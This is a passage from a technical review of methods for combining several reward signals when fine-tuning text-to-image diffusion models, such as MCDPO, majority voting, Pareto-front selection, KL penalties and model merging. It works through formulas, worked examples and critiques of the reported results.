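Their method, MCDPO, tells the network which image won on each dimension. Every pair gets a vector $\gamma$ with five entries, one for the human vote and one for each scorer. An entry is 1 if the first image won, −1 if it lost, and 0 for a tie. The network receives this vector as an extra input alongside the prompt $c$. The loss is

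$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(x_w \mid c,\gamma)}{p(x_w \mid c,-\gamma)} - \log\frac{p(x_l \mid c,\gamma)}{p(x_l \mid c,-\gamma)}\right]\right).$$

In the dog example, the network learns to associate the first image with "wins on beauty, loses on faithfulness" and the second with the reverse, so it no longer has to treat the missing ball as part of what made the first image better. During generation, the developer requests a win on every dimension, and guidance pushes the image away from a loss on every dimension.

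The paper's version of the loss also includes the base model's probabilities, but they cancel when the terms are added, leaving the shorter form above. Unlike ordinary DPO, this loss therefore doesn't compare the trained model with the base model, so nothing in it keeps the two close. The small learning rate and short training run presumably limit how far the trained model drifts.

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the table shows how often each version's images scored higher than the base model's. The average also includes MPS, another preference scorer.

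| Training | PickScore | Aesthetic | HPSv2 | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO on human votes | 75.0% | 62.6% | 71.8% | 60.4% | 62.6% | 66.7% |
| MCDPO, human votes only | 79.0% | 79.8% | 86.6% | 46.8% | 75.8% | 73.5% |
| MCDPO, all five dimensions | 86.2% | 91.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% | 82.9% | 81.5% |
| The same without dropout | 87.2% | 96.0% | 92.2% | 49.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

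Nearly half of the gain in the average appeared when the vector contained only the human vote, so that part can't come from separating dimensions. It probably comes from the extra input and the stronger guidance it allows. The best evidence that separating dimensions helps is the CLIPScore win rate, which rose from 46.8% to 57.6% when the vector went from one dimension to five.

Even so, the full method did no better than ordinary DPO on CLIPScore, the only one of the six measures that measures only prompt matching. On two other sets of prompts, it did worse than the published DPO model (50.7% against 53.5%, and 51.8% against 56.7%). Guiding generation towards CLIPScore alone raised the CLIPScore win rate to 59.0%, but aesthetics fell to 76.6%.

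The last row again shows an easy dimension crowding out a hard one. During training, MCDPO randomly replaces some entries of the vector with 0 so that the network can't always rely on the aesthetic label. Without this dropout, aesthetics improved further, but the CLIPScore gain disappeared.

A simpler way to avoid conflicts is to train only on pairs in which one image scores higher on every objective. Jang and colleagues found that MCDPO did better than this method with the same number of pairs. All of these comparisons use automatic scorers, four of which also supplied the training labels.

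### A majority vote among scorers

BalancedDPO has four scorers (HPS, CLIPScore, PickScore and the aesthetic score) each vote for one image in a pair, and the majority choice becomes the label for an ordinary DPO update. Each vote counts as +1 or −1, so differences in scale between the scorers don't matter. Ties are possible with four votes, and the paper describes two ways of handling them. Its formula takes the sign of the total, which is 0 for a tie and gives no update, but according to its text the second image wins.

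Tamboli and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with different ways of choosing the winning image. They measured each trained model's win rate against the base model, comparing the best of five images from each model on each score.

| Source of the label | HPS | CLIPScore | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes (ordinary DPO) | 70.7% | 57.2% | 56.2% | 52.9% |
| Aesthetic score only | 52.2% | 26.9% | 56.2% | 57.6% |
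| Raw sum of four scores | 69.7% | 31.7% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Normalised sum | 84.3% | 42.5% | 60.3% | 62.2% |
| Majority vote | 85.2% | 78.5% | 64.3% | 69.4% |

Training on the raw sum lowered CLIPScore almost as much as training on the aesthetic score alone, as expected, because the aesthetic score has a larger spread. The vote did best on all four scores. It also improved all four on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a newer model, with win rates between 58% and 64%.

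It is hard to explain why a model trained on PickScore's labels beat the base model on PickScore only 43.8% of the time, and the experiment may be too noisy for fine comparisons. The win rates also make small changes look large. For the majority vote, the average CLIPScore rose from 0.369 to 0.377, less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and PickScore rose from 0.1897 to 0.1899. The evaluation also wasn't independent of the training, because the same four scorers were used for both.

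Besides using the vote, BalancedDPO differs from ordinary DPO by replacing the reference model with the current model every 100 steps, which lets the generator move further from its base. With the vote but without these replacements, the win rates were 63.0% for HPS and 47.1% for PickScore, both lower than ordinary DPO's. The paper states that both reduced versions outperform ordinary DPO, but its figures contradict this.

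Voting also discards the size of each difference in score, as Tamboli and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose three scorers compare two images generated from a prompt for four cups. The scores are standardised, so a difference of 1 means one standard deviation.

| Scorer | Image with one cup | Image with four cups | Difference | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 | One cup |
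| Aesthetics | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.1 | One cup |
| Faithfulness | −1.5 | 1.5 | −3.0 | Four cups |

The image with one cup wins by two votes to one, although the differences sum to −2.8. DPO then gives this label the same weight as a unanimous one. If many pairs are like this, the generator will become less faithful in exchange for tiny gains in appearance.

Tamboli and colleagues suggest weighting the votes when one scorer matters more. With three scorers, this gives little control. If the other two scorers each have a weight of 1, any weight between 0 and 2 on faithfulness gives the same results as equal weights, because the other two still decide the result when they agree and faithfulness decides it when they don't. Above 2, faithfulness decides every pair, even when the two faithfulness scores barely differ.

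### Who chooses the weights

When rewards are combined by vote, choosing the scorers has the same effect as choosing weights. In Jang and colleagues' data, PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore had correlations of 0.42 to 0.47 with one another, while the aesthetic score was nearly unrelated to all three. A vote among these four therefore gives three votes to overlapping measures, and adding another preference scorer would shift the results further toward what they measure.

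The researchers training a model choose the weights, usually by trying a few settings and checking automatic scores. Lu and colleagues describe theirs as "empirically chosen". Their overall score uses the same weights, so it judges each method by the trade-off they had already chosen. For their editor, the conclusion is fairly robust, since GDPO also scores higher when the three grades count equally. If the other two grades split the remaining weight equally, the version that adds the grades first scores higher only when the instruction grade has more than about 72% of the weight. Reporting this break-even point would let readers with other priorities judge which version suits them.

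Developers could instead estimate the weights from human votes. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of preferring image $x$ to image $y$ as $\sigma\big(\sum_k w_k\,(r_k(x) - r_k(y))\big)$, and logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the recorded votes. On data like Jang and colleagues', the aesthetic score would probably get a weight near zero. But these weights are fitted to the images people voted on, and training soon produces different images, including some that exploit a scorer's faults. So developers still have to use new human votes to compare the trained models, as Ban and colleagues did on Arena's leaderboard.

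User votes are also the wrong evidence for some objectives, such as safety and the protection of people's likenesses. Users who like a picture can't judge how much the use of a likeness matters to the person shown, and their approval doesn't make an unsafe picture acceptable. For these objectives, a developer can require a minimum score regardless of how much users like the picture. A weighted sum of rewards can't guarantee that minimum.

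## Selecting outputs that no alternative beats on every objective

Weights determine how much gain in one reward offsets a loss in another. If one image is both more attractive and more faithful than a second, it is better whatever the weights, so several training methods use this kind of comparison to decide which images to train on.

### Sorting five images

One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. Images that no other image in the group dominates are called non-dominated, or Pareto-optimal, and together they form the Pareto front.

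| Image | Preference | Faithfulness | Images that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | none |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | none |
| C | 0.4 | 0.9 | none |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | B |
| E | 0.3 | 0.2 | A, B, C, D |

A has the highest preference score and C the highest faithfulness score, so no image dominates either. To dominate B, an image would need at least 0.7 on both rewards, and none of the others has that. The front is therefore A, B and C. Reversing the comparison gives a worst set, the images that dominate no other. Here it contains only E, and D belongs to neither set.

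Sorting compares scores only within the same reward, so multiplying every preference score by 1,000 would not change the result. This avoids the scale problem of raw sums. But the front applies only to these five images, and a sixth image at (0.8, 0.8) would remove B from it.

### What a weighted sum misses

For these five images, a weighted sum can select any point on the front. It selects B when preference has between 40% and 67% of the weight, A above that range, and C below it.

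A weighted sum can miss an image that no other image dominates. Suppose three images have preference and faithfulness scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). If preference has weight $w$ and faithfulness $1-w$, the weighted sums are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.45. The larger of the first two is always at least 0.5, so no weights select the third image, though neither of the others dominates it. With equal weights, GRPO would give the three images advantages of 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, and so discourage the only one with some of both qualities.

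Whether that is a mistake depends on what the developer wants. A generator that produced the first two images equally often would average 0.5 on both rewards, which is better than 0.45, but each user would get a picture that scores 0 on one of them. A developer who wants to avoid this can also use the harmonic mean of the rewards, which is low when any reward is low. It is 0.45 for the third image and 0 for the other two.

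### Training only on the front

Lee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parrot*, used dominance sorting to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on four rewards: aesthetics, human preference, CLIP's measure of text match, and a score for positive emotion. A language model first expands the user's prompt, and Parrot adds a marker that names one of the rewards. The generator then produces a batch of images, and Parrot sorts them on all four rewards. If $P$ is the front and $c_k$ is the prompt with the marker for reward $k$, the update follows

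$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P}\sum_t r_k(x_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{i,t-1} \mid x_{i,t}, c_k).$$

Parrot repeats this for each reward and adds the results. It trains the language model on the same rewards.

In the five-image example, with the preference marker, images A, B and C get weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. D and E get zero, so nothing pushes the model away from them directly. The formula also multiplies each update by the raw reward, so a reward on a larger scale still has more influence.

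Lee and colleagues report that Parrot outperformed several baselines. Of these, DPOK with a weighted sum trained only the generator and Promptist trained only the prompt expander. Parrot trained both, so comparisons with these two baselines don't isolate the effect of sorting.

### Win rates in place of scores

CaPO, which Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, selects pairs of images for a DPO-style update. It needs no human votes. The base model generates 16 images for each of 100,000 prompts, and CaPO converts every score into an estimated win rate against the other images for that prompt:

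$$R_{\text{ca}}(x_i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\sigma\big(r(x_i) - r(x_j)\big).$$

Suppose three images score 3, 1 and 0. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the first image a 0.88 chance of beating the second and a 0.95 chance of beating the third, which average to a win rate of 0.92. The other two images have win rates of 0.43 and 0.16. If the first image had scored 10, its win rate would rise only to about 1.00, so one extreme score can't overwhelm the other rewards.

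The conversion assumes that score differences follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Two of CaPO's three scorers, VQAscore (faithfulness) and VILA (aesthetics), don't follow it, so Lee and colleagues adjust both to approximate it. Widening a scorer's differences also spreads out its win rates and gives it more influence, so the adjustment can act like a weight.

Within a prompt, a higher score always gives a higher win rate, so the conversion doesn't change which images are on the front. CaPO picks the preferred image from the front and the rejected one from the worst set, after removing images that are in both. Write $I_\theta(x)$ for the amount by which the trained model's denoising error on $x$ is below the base model's. Leaving out the weighting of noise levels, the loss is

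$$\Big(\bar R(x^+) - \bar R(x^-) - \beta\,\big[I_\theta(x^+) - I_\theta(x^-)\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $\bar R$ is the average of an image's win rates across the scorers. Ordinary DPO always gains from widening the gap between the two images. CaPO stops at a target, which is large for a clear win and close to zero for a near-tie.

Averaging the win rates trades one reward off against the other, which sorting was supposed to avoid, and it can even reverse a pair. Suppose four images have win rates of (0.7, 0.3), (0.6, 0.15), (0.4, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.75) on two rewards. The first dominates the second and the third dominates the fourth, so CaPO may choose the first as the preferred image and the fourth as the rejected one. Their averages are 0.50 and 0.525, so the target is −0.025 and training slightly favours the rejected image.

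The table gives average scores on two generators. MPS is a human-preference scorer. "Summed" means choosing the images with the highest and lowest total win rates, and "merged" means training one model per reward and averaging the three models' weights.

| Training | SDXL: MPS | VQAscore | VILA | SD3 Medium: MPS | VQAscore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 11.30 | 0.826 | 5.953 | 13.39 | 0.908 | 5.793 |
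| DPO, frontier pairs | 11.54 | 0.834 | 6.294 | 13.55 | 0.909 | 5.922 |
| CaPO, summed | 11.62 | 0.834 | 6.258 | 13.56 | 0.912 | 5.833 |
| CaPO, merged | 11.44 | 0.835 | 6.259 | 13.60 | 0.911 | 5.896 |
| CaPO, frontier pairs | 11.66 | 0.839 | 6.340 | 13.58 | 0.914 | 5.943 |

Frontier pairs beat summed rewards on every score, but apart from aesthetics the differences are small. On SDXL, both versions won 61.2% of comparisons with the base model on MPS. The merged model was about as good on MPS and slightly worse on the other scores. (Its 11.44 on SDXL is probably an error, since it won 59.4% of the same comparisons.)

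Changing how the loss weights noise levels, which is unrelated to combining rewards, made a larger difference. When CaPO weighted all noise levels equally instead of giving more weight to the noisier ones, its SDXL win rates fell from 61.2% to 56.5% on MPS and from 79.2% to 70.8% on VILA.

The scorers in these comparisons also supplied the training rewards. GenEval was not a training reward, and CaPO raised the GenEval score from 0.55 to 0.59 on SDXL and from 0.68 to 0.71 on SD3 Medium. The paper gives no GenEval scores for summed or merged training, so the improvement can't be attributed to selecting from the frontier.

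Some evidence supports CaPO's calibrated loss on its own. With aesthetics as the only reward, DPO's images beat the base model's on VQAscore 46.4% of the time, while CaPO's did so 49.6% of the time. CaPO therefore lost less faithfulness to the prompt than DPO, and it also did slightly better on aesthetics.

### Best and worst sets for lettering

*POCA* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained AnyText, an open generator that draws specified words inside a picture. It used GRPO with 16 images per prompt and rewards for correct lettering, CLIPScore and HPS. POCA uses images on the front as positive examples and images in the worst set as negative ones, and gives every other image an advantage of zero. In the five-image example, it would train on A, B, C and E and ignore D.

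Sorting selects the images but doesn't determine how much each one affects training, so each selected image still needs an advantage that combines the three rewards. POCA's algorithm includes this "multi-reward advantage" but no formula for it.

POCA also moves gradually from mostly easy training prompts to mostly medium and hard ones. It ranks their difficulty at three points in training by how well the current model draws their lettering. The table shows the results for English. Sentence accuracy is the stricter of the paper's two measures of correct lettering.

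| Training | Sentence accuracy | CLIPScore | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (AnyText) | 70.4% | 0.883 | 0.262 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 72.5% | 0.897 | 0.271 |
| Best set only | 72.3% | 0.899 | 0.271 |
| Worst set only | 72.7% | 0.902 | 0.271 |
| Both sets | 73.8% | 0.900 | 0.270 |
| Harmonic mean of the rewards | 74.0% | 0.903 | 0.268 |
| Both sets + prompt ordering (POCA) | 76.5% | 0.899 | 0.269 |

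POCA beat ordinary GRPO by 4.1 points on sentence accuracy, but sorting contributed only 1.3 of them and prompt ordering 2.7. Training on the best set alone, as Parrot does, was no better than the weighted sum. The harmonic mean did about as well as sorting with both sets, including in Chinese (69.1% against 68.7%). These results support giving less weight to images with mixed scores, but they don't show that dominance sorting is the best way to do it. Fan and colleagues report no run that combined the harmonic mean with prompt ordering.

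### Moving a batch towards the front

A method can set better target scores for weak images instead of selecting images. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and four scorers: CLIP, HPS, and the ICT and HP scorers, which most of the same researchers introduced in 2025. Before training, the base model generates 50 images per prompt, and the method stores the scores of those on the Pareto front. It then generates new images and backpropagates through the scorers to move the new images' scores towards the stored ones.

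Optimal transport decides which image moves towards which point. Let $x_j$ be a new image, $y_m$ an image on the stored front and $R$ the list of an image's scores. The method chooses amounts $\gamma_{mj}$ to minimise

$$\sum_{m,j}\gamma_{mj}\,\lVert R(y_m) - R(x_j)\rVert^2.$$

With equal shares, every new image sends out the same total amount and every point on the front receives the same total. This stops the whole batch from moving towards one point.

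Every 100 steps, GPT-4o checks for signs of reward hacking. If it finds any, the method removes the scorer that GPT-4o identifies as the cause and returns to an earlier checkpoint. The method removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600. From step 800, training continued with only ICT and HP and no longer used the stored front. Instead, each image moved towards the images in its own group that dominated it.

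Only one optimal transport plan is possible in this last stage, because there is one starting point and the shares are equal. The loss pulls the image towards the average of the images that dominate it. In the five-image example, D moves towards B at (0.7, 0.7) and E towards (0.625, 0.6), while A, B and C stay where they are.

Ba and colleagues measured how often the trained model's image beat the base model's image on several scorers at once. If training changed nothing and the scorers were unrelated, the trained model's image would win on both scorers in a given pair 25% of the time, on all four 6% of the time, and on none 6% of the time. The ratios in the table are the weights on ICT, HP, CLIP and HPS.

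| Training | Wins on ICT and HP | Wins on all four | Loses on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICT only | 20.59% | 7.66% | 10.17% |
| HP only | 36.15% | 13.73% | 4.11% |
| HPS only | 20.77% | 8.03% | 3.06% |
| Weighted sum, 2:3:2:3 | 28.31% | 13.42% | 2.57% |
| Weighted sum, 4:4:1:1 | 29.53% | 12.44% | 3.74% |
| Prompt-specific bounds, summed | 29.84% | 13.66% | 3.49% |
| Prompt-specific bounds, separate | 28.25% | 10.78% | 6.68% |
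| Optimal transport | 47.98% | 17.10% | 2.39% |

The abstract's gain of 11 percentage points is the lead over HP-only training in the first column, but the 36.15% given there for HP-only training can't be right. The paper also reports that the HP-only model beat the base model on HP for 90.26% of images and on ICT for 52.45%. These rates add up to 142.71%, so the model must have won on both for at least 42.71% of images. The true lead is therefore at most 5.3 points.

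The lead over the weighted sums is much larger, but the last stage of training used only ICT and HP, the two scorers in that column. The paper doesn't test a weighted sum of just those two, so some of the lead may come from dropping the other scorers.

People also preferred the optimal-transport images, choosing them 79.57% of the time over the 2:3:2:3 weighted sum but only 61.29% of the time over HP-only training. The reported win rates all match whole-number counts out of 93. If each comes from 93 comparisons, the margin of error on the 61.29% result is about ten percentage points.

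### Whether a shared target causes reward hacking

Ba and colleagues trace reward hacking to a target that all prompts share. They write the usual loss as

$$C - \sum_k w_k R_k(x),$$

where $C$ is a constant. The highest score that a good image can reach differs between prompts, as their plots of ICT scores confirm. They argue that when $C$ is above what a prompt allows, training pushes the score beyond that limit and ruins the image.

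The argument fails for this loss because $C$ has no effect on the gradient. The loss keeps falling as long as the score rises, so a faulty scorer and the lack of a stopping point allow reward hacking. The claim that image quality falls once the score passes the limit is also asserted in the proof, not derived.

A shared target would matter in a loss such as $(C - R)^2$, which stops favoring higher scores once the score reaches $C$. With $C = 0.9$, the loss would still favor higher scores on a prompt whose good images reach only 0.6. Prompt-specific targets could help there, but the experiments give them little support. The run with separate bounds used such a squared loss and did worse than the weighted sums on the four-scorer measures, possibly because each reward's bound can come from a different image. In the five-image example, the bounds would be 0.9 and 0.9, and no single image reaches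 both.

### How much unreliable scorers matter

The second claim, that unreliable scorers make reward hacking worse, is more plausible, although the paper's theory assumes it. *Strong Reward Only*, which describes the same kind of framework, also concludes that using several rewards prevents reward hacking only if the scorers are reliable. The best evidence is an ablation with the stored fronts. Letting GPT-4o remove scorers raised the share of images that won on all four scorers from 7.35% to 14.89%, even though those four include the removed ones.

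It is less clear which scorers are unreliable. Ba and colleagues call ICT and HP strong because these scorers predicted human preferences with about 88% accuracy, against 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP. But part of the test data came from the earlier work on ICT and HP, where the researchers had used a rule to label images from expanded prompts as better. HPS failed 400 steps before CLIP, despite its higher accuracy. Training on ICT alone produced the highest share of images that lost on all four scorers.

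It is also doubtful that HPS was the score being hacked. For one prompt, human experts judged that reward hacking of HPS began at step 200. Yet the average HPS score fell from 0.256 at step 100 to 0.224 at step 500, while the ICT score rose from 0.784 to 0.866. Reward hacking should raise the exploited score, so these figures are at least as consistent with hacking of ICT as with hacking of HPS.

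### Where dominance stops helping

With many rewards, sorting eliminates few images. If 16 images receive unrelated scores, the expected number on the front is 3.4 with two rewards, 6.5 with three, 9.5 with four and 15.2 with eight. The front is smaller when the rewards are positively correlated and larger when they are negatively correlated.

A faulty scorer can also put a bad image on the front. Apart from ties, the image with the highest score on any one reward is non-dominated, however low its other scores are. If a third scorer gave image E the top score by mistake, E would join A, B and C on the front. Adding more scorers wouldn't remove it, because an image that is non-dominated on three rewards stays non-dominated on four, apart from ties. A weighted sum would at least count E's low scores against it.

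Sorting also ignores the size of differences. An image at (0.70, 0.70) dominates one at (0.69, 0.69), even if the scorers' usual error is 0.05. POCA could then treat one of two practically equivalent images as a positive example and the other as a negative one.

Dominance also doesn't determine which point on the front to choose. A is attractive but leaves out much of the prompt, C is faithful but plain, and sorting ranks them equally. Parrot, CaPO and POCA all use the reward values to decide how strongly to train on each image, which again raises the question of how to weight the objectives. Equal ranking is unacceptable for safety, because an unsafe image can be on the front simply by being the most attractive. A developer who requires a minimum safety score has to discard the images below it before sorting the rest.

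## Drift limits, merged models and adjustable trade-offs

Developers can also handle conflicting objectives without changing how they add the rewards together. They can limit how far training moves the generator from its base model, or train a separate model for each reward and merge the models later.

### What a KL penalty protects and costs

A KL penalty discourages every change in the model's outputs, so it protects abilities that no scorer measures. But it also limits the improvement the developer wants and preserves the base model's faults.

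*PRDP* (2024) measured this cost on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its method takes two images $x_a$ and $x_b$ for the same prompt and trains the model towards

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_a)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_b)} = \frac{r_a - r_b}{\beta},$$

so with a larger $\beta$, the same lead in reward changes the images' relative probabilities less. The reward was an aesthetic score that ignores the prompt, and the training prompts were 45 animal names. HPSv2 and PickScore, which respond to both the prompt and the picture's appearance, played no part in training. DDPO is an earlier method without a KL penalty.

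| Training | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 0.2155 |
| DDPO | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 0.1989 |
| PRDP, $\beta = 0.1$ | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 0.2038 |
| PRDP, $\beta = 1$ | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 0.2199 |
| PRDP, $\beta = 10$ | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 0.2212 |

DDPO and the weakest penalty produced similar pictures for every animal. The strongest penalty kept both held-out scores slightly above the base model's but removed more than half of the aesthetic gain. Those two scores also reward beauty, so the prettier pictures may hide some loss in prompt matching. The evaluation used the training prompts, so it doesn't show what happened to other subjects.

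These values of $\beta$ don't carry over to other rewards because the scales differ. The aesthetic score varies by whole points and HPSv2 by hundredths, and the paper's other runs used a $\beta$ of 0.00003 or less. Its code also averages the log-probabilities over 50 denoising steps instead of adding them, which makes the penalty fifty times weaker than in the formula.

### Clipping that fails to limit updates

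GRPO's clipping should also limit drift, but *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that the upper clipping limit, which restrains training on good images, almost never takes effect on flow models.

For the bell curve of a single denoising step, let $\Delta\mu$ be the old centre minus the new one, $s$ the standard deviation and $\epsilon$ the random noise drawn. The logarithm of the probability ratio is

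$$\log\rho = -\frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2s^2} - \frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon}{s}.$$

The second term averages zero, but the first is negative whenever the model has changed, so most ratios fall below 1. If the centres are one standard deviation apart, about 61% of the ratios are below 0.8 and only 25% are above 1.2. The lower limit therefore soon stops training on bad images, but the upper limit often doesn't stop training on good ones. In Wang and colleagues' Flow-GRPO run, no ratio passed the upper limit at any step.

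GRPO-Guard removes the first term and multiplies the rest by $s$, leaving $-\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon$, which is centred on zero. It also rescales the loss at each step, which reduces the difference in gradient size between steps from a factor of about 20 to about 2.5.

The table compares ordinary training (Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DanceGRPO on FLUX.1-dev) with GRPO-Guard. Quality is the average of three scorers not used in training, with the base model's score set to 1.

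| Generator and reward | Reward score, ordinary | Reward score, GRPO-Guard | Quality, ordinary | Quality, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD 3.5, lettering | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD 3.5, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX, lettering | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

GRPO-Guard reached about the same reward as ordinary training in the same number of steps and avoided most of the quality loss, except when Stable Diffusion was trained on GenEval. It also preserved prompt following when Stable Diffusion was trained on lettering. Ordinary training lowered the model's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.52, while the score with GRPO-Guard was 0.65. Some of the benefit may come from GRPO-Guard's lower learning rate.

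The PickScore row shows a weakness of the quality measure, because the average quality score rose with ordinary training even though faces became nearly identical and bodies became distorted.

None of these runs used a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues' KL penalty also preserved image quality but slowed training, so the main benefit of GRPO-Guard may be speed. GRPO-Guard doesn't fully replace the penalty, because clipping compares the model only with the version that produced the latest rollouts, and many small permitted updates can still take it far from the base model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better clipping also can't correct a faulty scorer.

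### Limiting the length of the velocity

Pan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *NORMGUARD*, target drift in the length of a model's predicted velocities. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with DiffusionNFT, DPO and AWM, which weights the velocity-prediction loss by the advantage. All three methods made the velocities 5% to 15% longer than the base model's.

If every velocity is too long by a factor of $1+\delta$, generation overshoots, and a latent that should have been $x_0$ becomes $(1+\delta)x_0 - \delta\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the starting noise. An excess of 10% raises the latent's average squared size by roughly 20%. In the finished picture, this appears as harsh contrast and oversharpened edges. Shortening the velocities during generation didn't help, because the trained weights had adapted to the longer ones. Pan and colleagues therefore add a penalty during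 training:

$$\lambda\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{\lVert v_\theta\rVert^2 - \lVert v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}{\lVert v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}\right).$$

Suppose the base model predicts $(1, 0)$. The length penalty is $0.21\lambda$ for a prediction of $(1.1, 0)$ and zero for $(0, 1)$, which has the same length as the base prediction. A KL penalty would be very small for the first and large for the second. The length penalty therefore lets the model change what it draws, so it can't stop the model from drawing the wrong thing.

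The tests covered seven combinations of generator, training method and preference reward. Two vision-language judges preferred the images from the constrained runs in all seven, and a detector of generated images scored them as more realistic in six. The training reward changed by at most 0.011. None of the tests measured counting or the position of objects.

On a small FLUX.2 model, the realism score after 200 iterations was 0.274 with the length penalty and 0.240 without it. The run without it had scored 0.259 at iteration 160, so stopping training earlier would have given some of the same benefit. Combining the length penalty with a KL penalty worked better, with realism at 0.329 compared with 0.256 for the KL penalty alone, and PickScore fell only from 0.903 to 0.899. The comparison with no KL penalty appears to use the iteration-160 checkpoint as its baseline, so the runs in that test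 may not all have had the same amount of training.

### Averaging specialists

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one copy of a model for each reward and average the copies' weights:

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \sum_i\lambda_i = 1.$$

The proportions $\lambda_i$ are chosen after training, so two rewards need only two training runs. Training a separate model for each balance, with the proportions varied in steps of a quarter, would take five runs for two rewards and fifteen for three.

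How well the average scores depends on how each reward varies with the weights. Suppose a model has two weights $x$ and $y$, both 0 in the base model, and the specialists end at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If the rewards are $1-(x-1)^2-y^2$ and $1-x^2-(y-1)^2$, each specialist scores 1 on its own reward and −1 on the other. Their average, $(0.5,0.5)$, scores 0.5 on both, which is the highest possible total.

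If the rewards are instead $1-(x-1)^2$ and $1-(y-1)^2$, the average scores 0.75 on both, because averaging halves each specialist's changes even when they don't conflict. Joint training could have reached $(1,1)$ and scored 1 on both.

Averaging can also fail if the specialists are so far apart that the models between them don't work. Rame and colleagues expect good results when all the specialists start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it, but warn that averaging doesn't work for networks trained from scratch. Limiting how far the specialists drift should therefore make them easier to merge.

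Their image experiment is a mild test because both rewards were aesthetic scores, so it didn't test preference against faithfulness. One scorer, *ava*, was trained on the AVA dataset of rated photographs and the other, *cafe*, on a mix of real-life and manga images. The averaged models did better than a model trained on both rewards together. With 10% or 20% of the weight on the *cafe* specialist, the averaged model scored higher on *ava* than the *ava* specialist did. But training on *ava* had also raised the *cafe* score, so the two objectives partly agreed.

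Averaging achieved less where objectives conflicted more. Training a model to locate small objects in photographs made it worse at locating large ones. An equal average of the specialist models for small, medium and large objects only returned performance to about the starting level, and joint training did no better.

Ban and colleagues provide better evidence for image generators. They averaged two models trained with different rewards, and the resulting model had the highest win rate of their FLUX.2-dev models.

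### One student, several teachers

*Flow-OPD* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a new model to imitate the specialists instead of averaging their weights. All the models start from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In the table, DeQA is a learned score of image quality, and "mixed rewards" means GRPO on a weighted sum of the rewards.

| Model | GenEval | Lettering | DeQA | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
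| Base model | 0.63 | 0.59 | 4.07 | 21.64 |
| GenEval specialist | 0.94 | 0.65 | 4.01 | 21.53 |
| Lettering specialist | 0.64 | 0.92 | 4.06 | 21.69 |
| PickScore specialist | 0.51 | 0.69 | 4.22 | 23.19 |
| DeQA + PickScore specialist | 0.64 | 0.66 | 4.23 | 23.02 |
| Mixed rewards | 0.73 | 0.83 | 4.33 | 21.84 |
| Merged specialists, then mixed rewards | 0.84 | 0.86 | 4.18 | 21.87 |
| Flow-OPD, supervised start | 0.91 | 0.92 | 4.29 | 21.83 |
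| Flow-OPD, merged start | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4.31 | 23.05 |

Fang and colleagues argue that training on a single reward severely damages other abilities, but the table shows only one large loss, the PickScore specialist's drop to 0.51 on GenEval. Most other scores held steady or rose.

A KL penalty may explain why the damage was so limited. The first three specialists are published Flow-GRPO models, and the GenEval specialist's DeQA score matches the one Liu and colleagues reported with the penalty. The lettering specialist kept a GenEval score of 0.64, compared with 0.52 in Wang and colleagues' run without a penalty. But PickScore training shows the opposite pattern. Wang and colleagues' unpenalised run reached a similar PickScore but had a GenEval score of 0.67, so the damage evidently depends on the details of the run as well as the reward.

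Fang and colleagues also added rewards one at a time. The GenEval score was 0.94 when GenEval was the only reward, then fell to 0.89 after they added a reward for lettering, 0.82 after PickScore and 0.73 after DeQA. They attribute the decline to opposing gradients, but each new reward also leaves a smaller share of the training signal for GenEval, so its score could fall even if the gradients didn't conflict.

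Flow-OPD first gives the student a good start, either by averaging the specialists' weights or by supervised training on their images. The student then generates its own images. At each noisy stage $x_t$, the specialist for that type of prompt supplies a target velocity, and a second teacher, trained on DeQA and PickScore, supplies another for every prompt. Apart from a factor that depends on $t$, the loss is

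$$\lVert v_\theta - v_{\text{specialist}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert v_\theta - v_{\text{aesthetic}}\rVert^2.$$

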